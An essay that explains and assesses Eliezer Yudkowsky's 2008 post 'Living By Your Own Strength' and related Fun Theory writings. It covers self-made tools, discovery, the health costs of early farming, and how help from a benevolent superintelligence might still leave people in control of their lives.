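# Yudkowsky's "Living By Your Own Strength" and doing things ourselves after superintelligence

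## The post and the Fun Theory Sequence

"Living By Your Own Strength" is a short essay about how much of a good life people ought to be able to make for themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it on 22 December 2008, in a series of blog posts about what living in a very good future would be like. He argues that people lose something when they live by tools and knowledge they could not have produced, and that a future with far more powerful machines need not make that loss worse.

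Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who works on the foundations of artificial general intelligence, AI that can solve problems in any domain. *The third book of rationality* (2018), a reader's abridgement of his essays, says this work drove much of his writing on human reasoning. It also says he expects AI to surpass people in an "intelligence explosion" that will probably bring social upheaval.

The essay first ran on Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote there, and later on the community blog LessWrong, every day for about two years, according to *Rationality*, another part of the same abridgement. LessWrong now hosts the posts. About half of them belong to themed sets called sequences, according to LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, and a 2015 ebook collected many but not all of the posts. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally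 intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities. In his posts on the good future, Yudkowsky mostly assumes that very capable AI has arrived and considers what people would then do with their days.

In this report, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose aims are good for people, and also for the research that would produce one. The research is hard partly because the machine's goals have to stay harmless as circumstances change and as what people want done about them changes. Fun Theory is instead about what would make a very long life in a much better world worth living. The name is older than the sequence. In *Fun Theory*, a web page from January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether an enhanced human would need artificial danger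 to have any fun.

### Why nobody wants to live in utopia

George Orwell complained that the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, would attract nobody. *Fun Theory*, an encyclopaedia article on GreaterWrong (an alternative site for reading LessWrong), quotes the complaint and extends it to secular utopias. The problem is partly practical, because few people will work towards a better future if nobody can imagine one they would want to live in. Opponents of life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) use the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument. A similar argument about AI is that once superhumanly intelligent machines look after every need, life will have no challenge and therefore no fun.

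According to the article, people who design utopias tend to pick one thing humans value and maximise it. If they choose pleasure, for instance, the best world is one in which everybody lies still while a machine stimulates their pleasure centres, known as wireheading. But people also want love, company, learning, beauty and difficulty, and a world that lacks any of these may be very unpleasant however much it has of the rest. "Fun" is therefore a misleadingly light word for the subject, which is close to what Greek philosophers called eudaimonia, a flourishing life.

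Yudkowsky uses the word eutopia for a future that is actually good to live in, rather than one that only sounds perfect. He does not expect it to look comfortable to people today. In *Eutopia is Scary*, another post in the sequence, he contrasts his own attempt to imagine such a world with proposals that would alarm nobody. The world he imagined was ridiculous, and he would have been out of place in it, but it also began to persuade him. He started to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, since all they do is take the fun out of science.

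"Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", which opened the series on 17 December 2008, offers a way to test a proposed utopia without living in it. People judge utopias by imagining the moment they hear the good news, such as that they need never work again. They should instead imagine an ordinary day ten years later, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, part of a LessWrong project to reread the old essays in order. Yudkowsky (2009) makes this the first law in *31 Laws of Fun*. His example is a tired and hungry peasant who is delighted to learn that heaven has golden streets and no labour, but who two months later still has golden streets and nothing to do.

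The second law is meant to prevent a different mistake, filling a utopia with things people think they ought to enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is singing hymns in heaven. A reader who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the last two chapters of Revelation, the main biblical description of heaven, don't mention endless hymns. Another replied that the popular picture still includes them. The objection is fair as a point about the Bible, but it doesn't affect the method, which applies to whatever picture people actually hold.

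The word "adapted" raises a harder problem. People might adapt to almost anything, especially if they can alter their own minds. One reader of the laws remarked that many people would happily live in a world that broke some or all of them if they could also change themselves to enjoy it more. An ordinary day might then feel splendid in a world that nobody today would choose. The test can therefore identify a bad utopia whose appeal fades, but passing it proves little. Judging which contented lives are worth wanting requires some further standard.

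### Good work instead of no work

*High Challenge*, which Yudkowsky published on 19 December 2008, begins with a familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work, including engineering, while people own the capital and sit back. To avoid boredom, people will play wonderful computer games. Games contain tasks that take effort, so programs will help players through the hard parts. But it is wasteful for one programmer to make a game harder while another makes it easier, so the game should be easy from the start. Yudkowsky follows this reasoning until the player is staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN", and adds that perhaps a robot could do that too.

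This is a reductio ad absurdum of the premise that people play for gold and experience points, the tokens a game gives for success. If the tokens were what mattered, the winning screen would be the best game ever made. One commenter's experience supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. This player called caring about the tokens empty and pointless, had played for self-improvement for several years, and found a game significantly fun only if it meant failing repeatedly before getting good. Yudkowsky calls a computer game "synthetic work", which is less stressful than most real work but more artificial and isolating. He proposes that the slogan for the future should be "removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work", rather than getting rid of work.

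He also distinguishes two kinds of goal. Some concern a three-dimensional state, a snapshot of the universe that should have some property P. Others concern a four-dimensional state, which includes time, so that what has value is a whole stretch of activity. Only the second kind can serve as the long-run meaning of a life, because a goal of the first kind is over once it is achieved. One reader doubted the distinction, arguing that memories are physical, so a snapshot of the final moment already contains the journey in the traveller's head. That objection works only if nobody minds whether the memories are true. If two people on a podium have identical memories of a hard race, but one ran it and the other acquired the memory an hour ago, a snapshot of their heads would not show that difference in their histories.

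Yudkowsky writes that in a race worth running, the other racers are real, the runner may win or lose, and the result comes from the runner's own skill and willpower rather than a button marked "Win". But he allows a large exception. If someone has worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends on the way, and an alien superintelligence then offers the cure for thirty dollars, he says that person should "shut up and take it", because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any enjoyment in solving the problem. The essay is therefore about what is left to do after such problems are solved, and it gives no reason to keep useful machines from people who need them.

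A Buddhist heaven of passive experience would need no challenges, so why do anything after superintelligence? Yudkowsky's reply in *High Challenge* is mostly a report of preference. Natural selection built human minds to solve problems, but he concedes that "it's human nature" justifies nothing by itself. His reason is that he does not want to become more passive, and a "happy blob" is not what he wishes to be as a human being. Many readers will share that wish. Readers who still don't share it after real reflection will find little in the essay to change their minds, and every later argument for effort in the sequence inherits this limit.

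One aside in the essay raises the question of own strength, meaning what people can do with their own bodies and minds and with tools they understand and could make. Yudkowsky notes that a runner never designed his own leg muscles, so he races on strength that is not his. A contest between robot cars, he says, would be a purer test of their designers. Readers asked how that could be, since the designers had not designed their own brains. Yudkowsky answered that he had written "purer", not "pure". On this view, a person's strength is his own to a greater or lesser degree. Nobody can make himself from nothing, but someone who designed his own legs would be relying more on his own strength than someone running on muscles he does not understand.

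### Where the post comes in

"Living By Your Own Strength" followed three days later. It was the fifth of the series to appear, after posts on novelty and the senses, and GreaterWrong's dated archive places all five between 17 and 22 December. In the later arrangement, listed in the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, it is sixth of 26 posts. It comes between "Sensual Experience" and "Free to Optimize", which is about how much help a person can take from a stronger agent and still steer their own life. That arrangement is by topic. On the blog, according to GreaterWrong, "Harmful Options" and "Devil's Offers" both came out on 25 December, before "Free to Optimize" on 2 January 2009.

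The post's place in the sequence helps show what it adds. "High Challenge" calls for real effort. "Sensual Experience" calls for a world that fully engages people's senses, bodies and brains, one more like the ancestral savanna than a windowless office, unless those brains and bodies are changed to suit other surroundings. A person could have both and still depend at every moment on devices they don't understand. For example, a pilot may fly with great skill and total absorption but have no idea how the aircraft works. The post argues that something is missing from such a life, and it traces part of modern people's alienation to tools they neither understand nor could make, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*.

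### Laws 10 and 11

Yudkowsky published his list of laws on 26 January 2009, a little over a month later, and drew two of them from the post. The tenth begins with hunter-gatherers, who made their own bows, baskets and flutes, then hunted and played music themselves. Imagined futures, by contrast, usually offer "more and more neat buttons that do less and less comprehensible things for you". Yudkowsky tells anyone imagining a utopia to ask what interesting things its inhabitants could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies "or tools they understand how to build".

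That last phrase requires only that the inhabitants know how to build the tools they use, not that they build all or even most of them. A carpenter who buys a chisel but could forge one meets this standard, as does an engineer who could build the radio she bought. Almost nobody who owns a smartphone meets it, because almost nobody could build one.

The eleventh law is "Living in Eutopia should make people stronger, not weaker, over time." Eutopia's inhabitants should seem more formidable than people today. Yudkowsky refers readers to his earlier essay "Tsuyoku Naritai", whose Japanese title means "I want to become stronger".

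The tenth and eleventh laws come from the same post, but a society could satisfy either one and break the other. A village of potters and bowmakers who understand every object they own, but learn nothing new for a thousand years, satisfies the tenth law and fails the eleventh. People who receive a more powerful brain implant each year, sealed and too complex for them to understand, grow steadily more formidable but fail the tenth. Yudkowsky evidently wants people's power to keep growing while they still understand it, which is much more demanding than a return to handicrafts.

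Readers have disagreed about how far the list's laws apply to real life. The list offers its advice to "the would-be author or futurist", but an author needs characters whom readers will follow, while a futurist needs to know what would be good for actual people. One early commenter questioned tying Fun Theory so closely to storytelling, because he loved watching the television drama *House* but would have hated to be anyone in it. Later, a reader complained that the laws improve only the environment and ignore the option of acting on the brain's feelings directly. Another replied that the list was a guide to fictional utopias, and that a population in vegetative bliss would make a poor story. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky discusses real-life applications in his guide to the sequence, so the list could not be meant for authors alone.

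The third reader was right. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes between real futures and fiction in three of the laws. In the sixth, he advises writers to prefer savanna-like worlds because their audience is human, but he leaves open the possibility of altering real brains and bodies. In the fourteenth, on living beside vastly superior minds, he allows that real people might change their emotions so as not to mind being unnecessary, which characters in a story for human readers cannot do. In the twenty-fourth, he rules out abolishing pain entirely in fiction but leaves open whether a real world should do so. Laws 10 and 11 make no such distinction, so he seems to have meant them for both. But the list, by its own description, leaves out "all the background theory", so it can only state the rules. Whether real people would be better off under them depends on the argument in the post.

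Yudkowsky had earlier given hunter-gatherers less credit. In 2002, members of a mailing list discussed the scientist and author Jared Diamond's argument that farming was to blame for disease and inequality. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Was agriculture a mistake?*, replied on 2 April that from his perspective the answer hardly mattered. The important division in the history of life, he wrote, was between the time before and the time after the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and one had to expect life before it "to suck". He added that people were far outside their ancestral environment, and that things would stay strange until they got rid of the hunter-gatherer's body and mind altogether.

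Yudkowsky's 2002 message and "Living By Your Own Strength" both start from the mismatch between modern life and the conditions in which humans evolved. In 2002 his solution was to change humans, and he saw nothing in the forager's way of life that was useful for thinking about the future. By the end of 2008 he was using the forager with a home-made bow as the example by which to judge a utopia. The 2002 message also says that agriculture had been worth it for him personally because "I like knowing stuff", which fits oddly with the later essay. Other people discovered most of what anyone knows in a farming and industrial civilisation, and the essay counts such knowledge among the things people have only borrowed.

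## The argument for living by your own strength

Borrowed strength is power that a person uses but could not have produced, such as an antibiotic, a lift, or a theorem she has only been told is true. Almost everyone in a rich country depends on it from the time they wake up.

According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, Yudkowsky begins with hunter-gatherers, who made their own bows, baskets and flutes. He says people now live partly as strangers to their "design environment", the conditions for which evolution fitted them, because they use so many tools that they neither understand nor could make. He adds that discovering something for yourself is much more fun than reading it in a book. He concedes that present civilisation depends on specialisation, in which each person does one kind of work and trades for the rest, so he is not telling anyone to go back to the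 savanna. But he argues that people specialise this heavily to stay alive efficiently, and that with a surplus of power they could instead treat life as "a road to internalizing new strengths".

Yudkowsky concludes only that the trend towards more numerous and less comprehensible tools can stop. Any reason for wanting it to stop has to come from his claims about alienation and discovery. If those claims are false, a surplus of power would let people weave their own baskets but give them no reason to.

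To illustrate the concession about specialisation, suppose a baker can earn the price of a lamp in one hour, but would need two hundred hours to learn to build one and then build it. While she has to bake to eat, building the lamp instead of buying it costs her 199 hours of wages. If machines already provide her food and housing, she can spend those hours without losing anything she needs. She still gives up whatever else she would have enjoyed doing, so she has to find lamp-building worthwhile in itself.

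One reader in the group rereading asked whether anyone would want to make their own tools and have no time to learn what interests them, when they could buy tools from an expert and concentrate on their lives. The reader is plainly right about the baker who must earn her living. The choice is less stark for someone with a surplus, but a violinist with no interest in glue and varnish would still do better to buy the violin.

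The same reader argued that a team of specialists will solve a crime much faster than one detective alone, and that our ancestors, working on their own, made less progress than we do. Yudkowsky agrees that speed matters in urgent cases, such as when a murderer is at large, since he would have the cancer researcher accept the alien's cure. His argument applies to activities like reading a detective novel, where people don't usually skip to the last page just because it is faster. He expects such activities to fill more of life once the urgent problems are solved.

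### Making, understanding and discovering

A person may be able to make a tool, understand how it works, or have discovered how it works without being told. Yudkowsky's argument draws on all three, but people often have one without the others. For example, someone might be able to make a candle without understanding how it burns, or understand how an electric light works without being able to make one.

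Anyone with tallow, string and a pot can make a candle in an afternoon by repeatedly dipping the string in the melted fat and letting it harden. Candle-makers did this for centuries without knowing what happens in the flame. The heat melts the fat, the wick draws up the liquid, the liquid turns to vapour, and the vapour burns. A person can read that explanation in a few seconds, or discover part of it by blowing out the candle and holding a lit match in the trail of smoke, a little above the wick. The flame travels down the smoke and relights the candle.

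An old-fashioned light bulb is easier to understand than to make. A current heats a thin wire until it glows, and the wire doesn't burn away because the glass keeps oxygen out. A schoolchild can understand this, and could discover some of it with a battery and a strand of fine wire. Hardly anyone could draw the tungsten into wire, blow the glass and pump out the air, let alone build the power station. To most of its users, a modern LED lamp is an opaque tool, meaning that they don't understand at all how it works.

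Yudkowsky's tenth law refers to "tools they understand how to build", which puts more weight on skill than on theory. The candle-maker, who has the skill without the theory, therefore arguably passes. The schoolchild arguably fails for lack of skill, although she knows some of the theory and could better explain why her light shines.

Even experts may not fully understand what they make. In *Which Future?*, a talk about the risks of powerful technology, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. The unexpected fallout killed people, in numbers that are still disputed, and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. If being able to build something makes its power your own, the bomb's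 power belonged to its designers, but they did not understand it well enough to predict what it would do.

Discovery has a separate benefit. Someone who has worked out a proof can often reconstruct it after forgetting a step, which someone who memorised it may not be able to do. But a person can discover how a thing works and still be unable to make it, like the child with the battery, and most people who make things by hand learned how from somebody else.

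### Pleasure and danger

Two reasons to prefer living by one's own strength are that it is more enjoyable and that it is safer. The first reason rests mostly on the pleasure of discovery. Yudkowsky's twentieth law in *31 Laws of Fun* is that telling people truths they have not yet worked out "is not always helping them". On this view, even a comprehensive and accurate encyclopaedia can deprive its readers of that pleasure, as a friend does by giving away the end of a film.

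Another participant in the rereading objected that some people find both discovery and reading awful. The commenter added that very intelligent people forget this because the people around them are not representative. This is a good objection to the claim that discovery is fun for everybody, but a weaker one to the claim that it is fun for many people, particularly if discovery includes working out why a sauce keeps splitting or finding a quicker way home. Neither the summary of Yudkowsky's argument nor the objection gives evidence of how many people enjoy discovery. It is still reasonable to claim that a good future should leave plenty to discover for those who want to, without making everybody a scientist.

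In his nineteenth law, Yudkowsky makes a safety argument about people who have grown strong enough to harm themselves without outside help. Stopping them may be too much interference, but he hopes that "by the time they can build the gun", they will know what happens when they fire it. Having to learn how to build the gun then acts as a lock on it, and he concludes that more dangerous options need more difficult locks.

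Yudkowsky made a related distinction in reply to a comment under the name of John C. Wright, the novelist whose *Golden Oecumene* he criticises in the laws. The commenter suggested that people with the mind-rewriting technology in Wright's books would also find ways to guard against its temptations. Yudkowsky answered that harm people manage to do themselves "through their own strength" differs from the temptations other people sell them, and even more from those a superintelligence could offer. In his example, a lone eighteen-year-old buying from a corporation of experienced neurologists is already dealing with agents of a higher order.

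Learning to build a thing is an unreliable safeguard, however. The designers of Castle Bravo had spent years on difficult physics and still did not know what would happen when they fired their device. An opaque tool is also not always more dangerous than one its user understands. A candle is far easier to understand than an electric light, but far more likely to start a fire. Engineers have added insulation and fuses so that people who know nothing about electricity can use electric lights safely. The danger depends on how much harm a tool can do when somebody misjudges it, and on whether someone competent has limited that harm. Yudkowsky's worry is reasonable for very powerful tools, but it is not much of a concern for a table lamp.

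The two reasons can also conflict. Wiring a lamp at home is more fun than buying one, but also more dangerous. Someone who cares mainly about safety may prefer a sealed device with no parts a user can reach, and Yudkowsky thinks people already have too many devices like that. His general preference for living by one's own strength therefore has to rest mainly on what it adds to a life, with safety as an extra reason in the most dangerous cases.

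### Did hunter-gatherers live by their own strength?

One reader doubted that it was accurate to describe our ancestors as living by their own strength, since men, women, children and slaves already divided the labour. Slavery was rare among small, mobile bands, but dividing work by sex and age was common, so the man who strung the bow may never have woven a basket. The claim that "our hunter-gatherer ancestors strung their own bows, wove their own baskets" can therefore be true of a band as a whole without being true of any one member.

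Research on cultural evolution, which studies how skills and beliefs build up as people copy one another, suggests a deeper problem. *How alienated should you be?*, a LessWrong essay on the separation between the individual and the group, summarises how the human drive to imitate allowed culture to accumulate, the drive to teach sped this up, and trade then allowed knowledge to split into specialised fragments. A good bow is probably the result of many generations of small improvements in choosing, drying and shaping the wood. No single hunter could have invented all of that in one lifetime, let alone the traps, poisons, baskets and knowledge of plants that went with it. A child who grew up on the savanna with no elders to copy would have been nearly as helpless there as someone from a modern city.

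Copying also works without understanding. An apprentice may dry the wood for months because his uncle did, without knowing what would go wrong if he stopped after a week. If his uncle happens to be a skilled bowmaker, the apprentice ends up with an excellent bow whose design he only partly understands.

Whether the bow was the hunter's own strength therefore depends on what "could have produced" means. If it means he could have invented the bow without a teacher, the bow was borrowed strength, and practically nobody has ever lived by their own strength. If it means he could make another one after being taught, the bow was his own strength, and he lived by his own strength far more than a smartphone owner does. Yudkowsky needs the second, more lenient meaning, and his tenth law fits it, since people can understand how to build a tool that somebody else invented.

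Under the lenient meaning, the contrast between hunter-gatherers and people today holds for making things but not for discovery. The hunter learned his craft from other people, much as a modern student learns from books, and surely more people make discoveries now than did on the savanna. Discovery was not a common pleasure that civilisation took away, so if it is valuable, it is valuable for other reasons.

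Since then, the share of a society's work that one person can see and learn has also shrunk. Yudkowsky notes in his laws that our ancestors lived in bands of around fifty. A curious girl in such a band could watch nearly everything it used being made, and could probably learn to make much of it before she was old. Nobody today could do the same with the contents of one hospital. People who divide labour among fifty acquaintances are much closer to the source of what they use than people who divide it among billions.

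It is less certain that distance from the makers causes alienation. *How alienated should you be?* quotes a student on a train into the city who felt "an overwhelming awe and love for the human race" because people had built the train. The student could not have built it, and evidently felt more at home in the world for depending on so many strangers. The essay's author later commented that eliminating alienation completely would probably mean eliminating individuality. The student's delight shows that people can respond to the same dependence in very different ways, so incomprehensible tools cannot be the whole explanation for alienation. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he claims only that such tools are part of the reason.

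### What farming cost

Research on early agriculture offers a different reason to think people lost something when they stopped foraging. Jared Diamond's essay on the subject, which prompted Yudkowsky's 2002 message, relies partly on skeletons from burial mounds in the Illinois and Ohio river valleys, where intensive maize farming replaced hunting and gathering around AD 1150. In the extract in Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, Diamond reports that the farmers had nearly 50 per cent more enamel defects indicating malnutrition than the hunter-gatherers. Bone damage from iron-deficiency anaemia was four times as common, and lesions from infectious disease three times. Life expectancy at birth fell from about twenty-six years to nineteen.

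Later researchers found a similar pattern elsewhere. Discover Magazine's *Early Farmers Were Sicker and Shorter Than Their Forager Ancestors* describes a review of many studies, which found that people became shorter and less healthy as they took up farming in places as far apart as Britain, Bahrain, Thailand and Tennessee. This happened regardless of when they started farming or which staple crop they grew. Relying on a few crops left farmers short of nutrients, and crowding helped infections spread. Average heights eventually recovered in most populations, especially in rich countries over the past 75 years or so.

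But the losses were not the same for everyone. Skeletons of the Natufians, an early people of the Near East, suggest that after they took up farming, men lived longer than before and women died younger, according to *The Impact of Transitions to Agriculture*, part of a W. W. Norton history textbook. Diet may also not explain all of the difference in height, according to a University of Utah lecture, because farmers who moved into a region may have carried genes for being short. Osteoarthritis, which comes from long years of hard work, was more common in foragers than in farmers. That could mean that farmers worked less hard, or only that they died before their joints wore out.

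Birth rates also complicate the life expectancy figures. According to the Norton textbook, farmers had far more babies than foragers. In a growing population, each generation is larger than the last, so a cemetery contains many people who died young and relatively few who died old. The average age of the skeletons will then underestimate life expectancy, even if the risk of dying at each age has not changed. This could explain some of the apparent fall from twenty-six years to nineteen. The damage to teeth and bones is better evidence that the farmers were less healthy.

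This evidence gives little support to Yudkowsky's premise about tools. Twelfth-century maize farmers presumably still made their own pots or knew the person who did, so their health suffered long before anyone owned a device they could not understand. Skeletons also can't show whether people enjoyed work such as weaving baskets. And the foragers' life expectancy of twenty-six years makes a poor case for going back to foraging, which Yudkowsky doesn't recommend anyway.

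The evidence does support his view that the gains from specialisation come with a loss. *How alienated should you be?* gives the example of early farming, which made groups stronger, chiefly because the same land could feed more people, but left many of those people eating worse. A way of life can therefore spread because it makes a society powerful, even though it makes many of its members worse off. The same could be true of a society that becomes ever more efficient by making each member understand less of it. Yudkowsky makes this point about the present world in a passage that GreaterWrong quotes, where he counts self-reliance among the standards by which it is flawed and says that nobody designed it to be good by those standards.

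### Can people take in new strengths?

The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that people with a surplus of power could make new strengths part of themselves. The reader who preferred to buy tools from experts replied that this is impossible beyond a certain point, because each person can learn only so much. That is true of people as they are now, since nobody will live long enough to master metallurgy, medicine and chip design, however much free time a machine provides.

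Yudkowsky is thinking of people who live much longer and may be able to improve their minds. But his laws limit how quickly they should do it. In the fifth, he says that people should not become smarter faster than they can integrate their new intelligence. In the twenty-third, he warns that tampering with minds is far more fraught than changing bodies or surroundings, and recommends small changes to the mind before large ones. These precautions are sensible, but they slow the process that would let people catch up with their tools.

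Suppose the knowledge behind the tools in ordinary use doubles every ten years, while each person's understanding grows by a tenth. Everyone becomes more capable each decade, as the eleventh law requires, but the share of their own tools that they understand falls by almost half, to 0.55 (1.1 divided by 2) of what it was. That share can rise only if people learn faster than their tools become more complicated, or turn down some tools until they are ready for them.

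A surplus of power can give people time to learn, but it can also produce new devices faster than anyone can learn them. A superintelligence would almost certainly produce them too fast to learn, so people could live by their own strength only if they left some of its help unused.

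## When an AI could do it for you: help, limits and choice

It is odd to turn down help that is good and freely available. Anyone who weaves a basket with a superintelligence at hand could have had a better one at once by asking. In a note on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, published in *David Udell's Shortform*, Udell argues that if a benevolent AI can painlessly put knowledge into people's heads, studying with books and problems in order to learn is "just masochism".

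Udell's argument works against anyone who studies only to know things. People who enjoy studying for its own sake can answer it, but their answer is fragile, because part of what they enjoy about solving a problem may be that it needed solving. Yudkowsky addressed this difficulty in several companion posts. Some of his answers concern how having help available affects a person who refuses it, and others concern what help a superintelligence should offer.

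### A way round every challenge

In "Harmful Options" Yudkowsky argues that extra options can hurt people, even though an ideally rational agent could ignore any option worse than what she was already doing. People feel a loss about twice as keenly as an equal gain, he says, so a diner who picks one dessert from fourteen may mostly notice the thirteen she gave up. He also describes an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or never saw it. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing both the menu effect and the cookie effect, so neither is a good basis for designing a future.

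His other example, which doesn't depend on those experiments, is a computer game with a side corridor, always visible, that leads past all the enemies to the goal and lets the player collect every reward on the way. Yudkowsky says in the seventeenth of the *31 Laws of Fun* that such a bypass makes the challenge feel less real "even if the cheat is diligently refused". A player who fights through the level faces an obstacle only because he chose to keep it.

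Two commenters on "Harmful Options" described games with something like the corridor. One said that the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* lead round almost every obstacle, and thought this undermined an otherwise well-designed game. The other played *Skyrim* on its harder settings and felt tempted to lower the difficulty after every bad battle, but still found the hard game more satisfying. The second case suggests that a bypass detracts from a challenge without ruining it.

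A superintelligence would offer people an easier alternative to doing nearly anything themselves. Yudkowsky does not conclude that somebody should take that alternative away. In the comments, he said that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He left open whether the same holds for a mind as far above adults as parents are above small children.

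### Being told the answer

The twentieth law, on truths that people have not yet worked out, refers to *Joy in Discovery*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote before the series began. The essay's main point is more cheerful than the law suggests. It opens with a story about a physicist who told his girlfriend on a walk that he was the only man in the world who knew why the stars shine. Why should it matter to him that he was the only one?

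Yudkowsky considers several explanations for the joy of being the first to discover something. The most charitable is that nobody struggles for months with a problem they can look up, so only first discoverers get the deep understanding and the thrill that follow such a struggle. A less charitable one is that people value what they worked hard for. The least charitable is that they enjoy beating everyone else. If the joy depends on being first, then Newton used up much of what physics had to offer. Worse, in a large enough universe, somebody has already discovered everything. Yudkowsky treats this as a reductio and concludes that a question is a mystery to anyone who doesn't know the answer, even if other people do.

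So a superintelligence takes nothing away from a person looking for an answer just by knowing it. But a reader pointed out that a neighbour, unlike a distant alien, "knows the answer and can tell you". Another reader no longer enjoyed adventure games, because whenever a puzzle became frustrating he looked up the solution online and lost the satisfaction of solving it. A superintelligence that answers every question presents the same temptation.

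Yudkowsky notes that working on a problem nobody has solved is a sure way to avoid spoilers, but this stops working once an AI can solve the problem on request. He also concedes that only one person per discovery can have the joy of telling their civilisation something it doesn't know. A superintelligence could make all the remaining discoveries first, and treating mystery as personal would not give people back that joy.

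### Help that leaves people in charge

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky turns from the person receiving help to the agent giving it. He warns that help can be so strong that people's choices no longer affect the outcome, or seem so reliable that they stop trying.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with money. An AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own work. It wants you to have at least a million, so it gives you $250. You seem to have done 99.975 per cent of the work, but if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. If you earn *e*, up to a million, the gift is 1,000,000 − *e*, so your total is 1,000,000 however much you earn. Now suppose the AI gives everyone a flat million instead. Your total is then 1,000,000 + *e*, so each dollar you earn leaves you a dollar richer.

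| | AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You earn $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| You earn nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but it leaves you more in control of what happens to you. An obvious objection is that once the AI has handed over the $250 and gone, you really would end up poor if you stopped working. Yudkowsky replies that the AI chose the gift by predicting your work, so if you were going to stop, it would have chosen a different gift. He accepts the awkward consequence that the value of help then depends on how the helper decided to give it. If the AI had chosen the flat million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would be steering you again.

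This seems to me to support accepting a great deal of help rather than refusing all of it.

People can get food, housing and medicine for free and still control their own projects, as long as the results depend on what they do.

The second danger is harder to remove. Yudkowsky compares it to the position of a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, who could still do plenty but may lack a strong enough reason to. An AI could hide how reliable its help is, but he rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

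Yudkowsky proposes a world with better rules and no further interference. He takes the idea from law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. He also uses the example of gravity. Nobody prays for gravity to spare an aeroplane, because everyone knows it has no exceptions, so engineers learn how it works and use it. A superintelligence could set up rules that are less harsh than nature's but just as consistent, then leave people to do what they can within them.

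Steady rules can have unwelcome results. One commenter gave the legal example of a good person who drives carelessly, hits a loathsome person who was driving well, and has to pay. Another reader doubted that improved rules could be simple. Applying rules about human welfare might require intelligence, and people would then still be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because they think in much the same way themselves. His answer applies to human judges but gives little reassurance about a superintelligence. He admitted that modern law already fails his test, and suggested that one person should be able to read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

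### The Culture and its Minds

The Culture, in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, is a rich and peaceful society run by superintelligent machines called Minds. Its human citizens are healthy and beautiful, and live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. In *Amputation of Destiny* Yudkowsky complains that they don't live by their own strength. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind, which never tells her to work it out for herself. The citizens also don't seem to get smarter as they age, though he thinks they should eventually become Minds.

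According to Banks, the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the wish not to feel useless. Its people satisfy that wish by doing good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot succeed, because the Minds could do the same work better and faster, and because there will eventually be nobody left to rescue. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the four children are "just along for the ride". He would either keep superintelligences off the field on which people live their lives or create people who don't mind being overshadowed. He would also avoid making the first superintelligence conscious, so that it does not take over as the main character in humanity's story.

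One reader defended the Minds by arguing that the Culture needs them to stop ambitious humans from seizing power. That may be true, but a Mind could prevent a coup without answering people's homework questions. The same reader also argued from the economics of trade that even a less productive partner has something to offer. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one of either. If the person makes a widget, the Mind can make one fewer widget and two more gadgets. Another reader replied that this holds only while the Mind's time is scarce. If materials are scarce, it would be more efficient to use the person's share to build another Mind. Even when trade does help, the person adds only two gadgets to a couple of thousand, and people who want to be needed want to contribute more than that.

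A more serious objection concerns people who become Minds themselves, since Yudkowsky can't keep them out of human society as easily as he can keep out machines. If everyone may grow at their own pace, somebody will want to grow very fast and will soon overshadow the rest. The reader who raised this objection said that stopping such a person because others aren't ready would be "an odd moral stance".

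### Alicorn's objection

The fullest direct criticism is Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012). She goes through Yudkowsky's laws by number, but her criticism is aimed at any set of laws of fun that everybody would have to live under forever. She argues that unless such a set were unassailable, some people would have to either accept unwanted changes to their minds or live in a world that is wrong for them.

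She complains that the tenth law leaves out what people can do for each other. People in the ancestral environment ate food that others had gathered and listened to music that others played. Modern buttons work because other people made them work. She says that gifts are good and that "Specialization is not evil." One commenter suggested amending the law to say that it is good to be able to do things for yourself, and sometimes also good to do things for others and let them do things for you.

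Yudkowsky could accept that amendment without changing much of his position, since his own twenty-first law warns against reducing people's need to deal with one another. The amendment also gives less support to an AI that provides everything than it may seem to. A flute from a friend is a gift partly because the friend spent an afternoon on it, and if the AI supplies every flute, people lose the chance to make them for their friends as well as for themselves.

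Alicorn also wants to choose the order in which she does things. She might like to play the flute now and not whittle one until "century seventeen". In a conversation she posted under the essay, a friend said that feeling unskilled was demoralising, and that for many people she knew it was the worst thing in their lives. Alicorn didn't mind people living by their own strength if they wanted to, but she objected to enforcing it, and did not want to eat bugs for fifty years while she worked out how to fire pottery. Another reader thought the bugs made the comparison unfair, since people might keep the tools they already have and go without only the future ones. That would spare her the bugs but would not answer her complaint that somebody could give her the better tool and won't.

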